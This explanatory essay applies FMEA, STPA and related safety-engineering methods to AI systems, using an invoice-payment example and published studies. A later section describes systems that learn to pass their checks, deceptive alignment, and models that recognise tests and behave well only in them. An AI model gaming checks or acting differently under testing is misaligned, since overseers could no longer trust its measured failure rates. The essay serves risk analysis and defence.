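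A single free-text field can undo this. If the draft includes a note to the clerk, the system might write that the supplier has confirmed a new account by phone, and the clerk might believe it. The company could replace the note with a fixed list of reasons for holding a payment.

Narrowing a system's task makes it less useful, especially when the work needs judgement. A good answer to a customer's complaint depends on tact, the law and what the customer has already been through. A company could have the system choose from 30 approved letters instead of writing its own. The main failure would then be choosing the wrong letter, and staff could count how often that happens. But if the letters suit only 70 per cent of complaints, people still have to answer the rest, and the company loses much of what made a general-purpose model attractive.

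Standards bodies also limit the scope of their guidance. ISO's June guidance on the risks of machine learning in medical devices excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). It may cover software that measures tumours in scans, but it doesn't cover chatbots for patients.

### Harm from parts that all work

Each line in an FMEA covers a single failure, usually with everything else working normally. Some harm happens even though every part works.

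Suppose a supplier changes banks. At 10:00 the AI system correctly copies the account number from the supplier's record into a draft payment. At 14:30 the clerk checks the draft against the record, finds that they match and releases the draft for the 17:00 payment run. At 15:00 the records team enters the new account, having confirmed it by phone. The payment still goes to the old account, which the supplier has closed. Everyone followed the procedure, so an analyst who looked only for a broken part or a careless person would not find the cause.

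System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, looks for this kind of problem. It treats an organisation or machine as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. An analysis has four steps:

1. State the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is money sent to the wrong place, and the hazard is an approved payment with an account number that is no longer valid.
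2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be unsafe. The answers are called unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, for example through missing feedback.

For the invoice task, step 3 might look like this:

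| Command | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if given | Unsafe at the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records team updates an account | The record keeps a closed account | The new account belongs to a fraudster | The update comes after the clerk has released a draft |
| The AI system drafts a payment | The supplier goes unpaid | The company has already returned the goods | The goods haven't arrived yet |
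| The clerk releases a payment | The supplier stops deliveries | The account number is wrong | The supplier's record is about to change |

Step 4 explains the lost payment. The clerk's information was right at 14:30 but out of date by 17:00, and the clerk received no notice of the change. A more accurate AI model would have made no difference. One solution is for the database to cancel every unpaid draft for a supplier whose account changes.

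An FMEA team that asked about timing at every stage might have found the same problem. STPA makes it harder to miss, because the analyst has to draw the feedback each controller receives, and a missing arrow is easy to see.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* applies STPA to the release of a language model. In its example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biological protocol, and the human override is delayed. A timely override could have stopped the answer, and the delay would have done no harm if the filter had rejected the request.

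### FMEA and STPA on the same product

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a program that generates images from text. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such programs. They then analysed three stages of the product's development and use:

| Stage | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions | Example from the STPA |
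|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | The team that sets filtering requirements delivers them too late |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 | New filters aren't ready when the product launches |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 | The client states the requirements late |

The FMEA and the STPA each produced 47 entries, but the entries differed in kind. The FMEA went through the data-processing steps one by one. It showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the program would serve artists from those groups less well. The STPA identified this problem too, along with problems in how teams communicate. For example, the product team received no feedback from the filter that checks finished images.

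The same lead author carried out all six analyses in the comparison, so ideas from one could easily carry over to another. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Nobody knows which of the 94 entries would cause trouble in practice. The counts also depend on what the researchers chose to include, since at the data stage they examined only four of the six commands in their diagram. The study is decent evidence that STPA draws attention to handovers between teams, but it can't show which method finds more of the hazards that matter.

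Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with STPA, because it is usually harder to change how parts of a system interact than to change one part. They recommend FMEA for people who know a particular process well and STPA for people with an overview of the whole system.

STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out. The invoice team can therefore use it to find that a late update is dangerous, but not to decide whether to fix that before dealing with smudged scans. To decide, the team could count how many suppliers change their accounts each year and how many of those changes fall between release and payment.

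### Opening up an end-to-end driving model

Older self-driving systems have separate modules for recognising objects, predicting movement and planning a path. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into driving commands. A conventional fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures behind it, and an end-to-end model would appear in it as a single box.

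Pitale and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, divide that box into parts such as the image encoder and the trajectory planner. Their example combines two published designs for driving models. They also translate AI failures into FMEA's guide words, so a hallucinated object becomes an "incorrect value" and an outdated training set becomes a "missing value". They then add safeguards and rate the failures again:

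| Failure | Original RPN (severity × occurrence × detection) | Safeguard | New RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees a pedestrian who isn't there, because engineers reduced its numerical precision to save memory | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | A monitor estimates how uncertain the model is | 63 |
| It mispredicts how other road users will move | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | A program checks predictions for consistency over time | 63 |
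| It doesn't know new road users such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Engineers keep adding new training data | 54 |
| It plans a physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | A program applies the laws of vehicle motion | 50 |

These improvements come from expert judgement, not an experiment. For all eight failures in the full worksheet, the RPN falls only because the detection rating drops to 1, which means almost certain detection. That is believable for the impossible manoeuvre, since a program can calculate that a car can't make a right-angle turn at motorway speed. It is much less believable for the imaginary pedestrian, because braking for a pedestrian is physically possible. The monitor therefore has to rely on signs of uncertainty, and Pitale and colleagues themselves say these false objects can look plausible. If the detection rating improved only from 4 to 3, the RPN would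 be 189 instead of 63.

The e-scooter result also counts the safeguard, new training data, under detection when it belongs under occurrence. The new data should make the failure rarer, but it doesn't help anyone notice the failure when it happens.

The method requires detailed knowledge of the model's architecture. Nvidia's engineers may have that, but a company that rents a language model doesn't. It can still copy the arrangement of safeguards, in which one monitor assesses the model's reliability, a separate program applies fixed rules, and the car follows only a plan that passes both. A single failure is then not enough to let a dangerous plan through, provided that the model and its monitor don't make the same mistakes.

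### Systems that learn to pass the check

An AI system adapts to a check if developers use the results to train it, so the check can get worse at finding faults. A salt-spray test doesn't get worse at finding corrosion as Ford tests more studs, because steel doesn't adapt to the test.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 draft payments are wrong, and a checking program catches 90 of them. The developers then train the system to produce drafts that pass the program:

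| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that the program catches | 90 | 5 |
| Wrong drafts that it misses | 10 | 20 |
| Share caught | 90% | 20% |

The figures are invented. The program rejects blank account numbers and accepts plausible ones, so training favours guessing over leaving a blank. Total errors fall from 100 to 25, but the number of wrong payments doubles. A team that still believed the program caught 90 per cent of errors would conclude from the five alarms that it had missed fewer than one wrong draft.

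The system in this example doesn't need a goal of its own. In the more extreme case of deceptive alignment, the system has such a goal and hides it. The worksheet entry in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rates the severity of deceptive alignment as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero", and the chance of detection as extremely low, because successful deception isn't obvious.

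That phrase is too vague to support a decision. On FMEA's scales, severity and detection would both be 10. The carmakers' Action Priority table then gives a low priority if occurrence is 1 and a high priority if it is 2. The worksheet can record the failure, its cause and its effect, but the priority depends on an occurrence rate that nobody has measured.

Ordinary trials may not supply the rate either. Suppose a system misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, but it recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is then:

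0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

There is about a 74 per cent chance that 300 test runs will show no failures, and the 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 1 per cent. Even a larger trial of 3,000 runs with three failures would give an upper bound of 0.26 per cent, far below the true rate. The formula is sound, but it only bounds the failure rate in tests.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends that, when data are missing, experts give estimates through formal procedures designed to limit bias. This is better than a guess by whoever fills in the worksheet. But if one expert estimates a probability of one in 100 and another estimates one in 10,000, the expected loss differs by a factor of 100, and averaging the two estimates adds no evidence.

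To make a check harder for the system to learn, a company has to keep it out of training and avoid using it to choose between versions of the system. If developers test 20 versions and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may be selecting the version whose errors the check misses. Evidence outside the system's control is safer. For example, a bank statement and a call to the supplier can show where the money went even if the system misreported it.

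ISO 26262's hazard analysis works better than FMEA when the failure rate is unknown, because it assumes the malfunction occurs. An AI team can do the same, as with planted context, by leaving the occurrence score blank and assuming the failure will happen. The assessment then depends more on limits to what the system can do than on estimates of how it will behave.

### Extend, supplement or replace

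Pitale and colleagues want to extend the old methods by adding AI failures to familiar worksheets. Schmitt and colleagues take the same approach with their worksheet for building models. Engineers already know the forms, and a carmaker can connect the results to its existing safety work. But a familiar form can make weak numbers, such as eight detection ratings of 1 that nobody has tested, look more reliable than they are.

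Others would keep the old methods for what they do well and add new ones. Abbaspour and colleagues call for using ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 together, and Rismani and colleagues see uses for both FMEA and STPA. The case for this approach is currently stronger, because malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and bad interactions need different remedies. But it takes a lot of time. Rismani, the lead author, spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and the analyses were still incomplete. At 10 hours each, applying two methods to 100 AI tasks would take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year. Most companies would have to reserve the second method for tasks that could do serious harm.

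Few papers clearly advocate replacing these methods outright. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* comes closest, because it calls for AI systems whose safety developers can prove. It compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers can't give such strong guarantees for current AI models, because they don't understand the models' internal workings well enough. The paper still keeps FMEA, fault trees and STPA as ways to study risk, and would sooner replace opaque models than these methods.

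A company can already get a limited guarantee by putting conventional software around the model. For example, engineers could prove that a short program blocks every payment to an account outside the supplier database. But the proof would cover only that rule. The program would still allow a payment to an outdated account in the database, and someone would have to think of that possibility before writing a rule against it.
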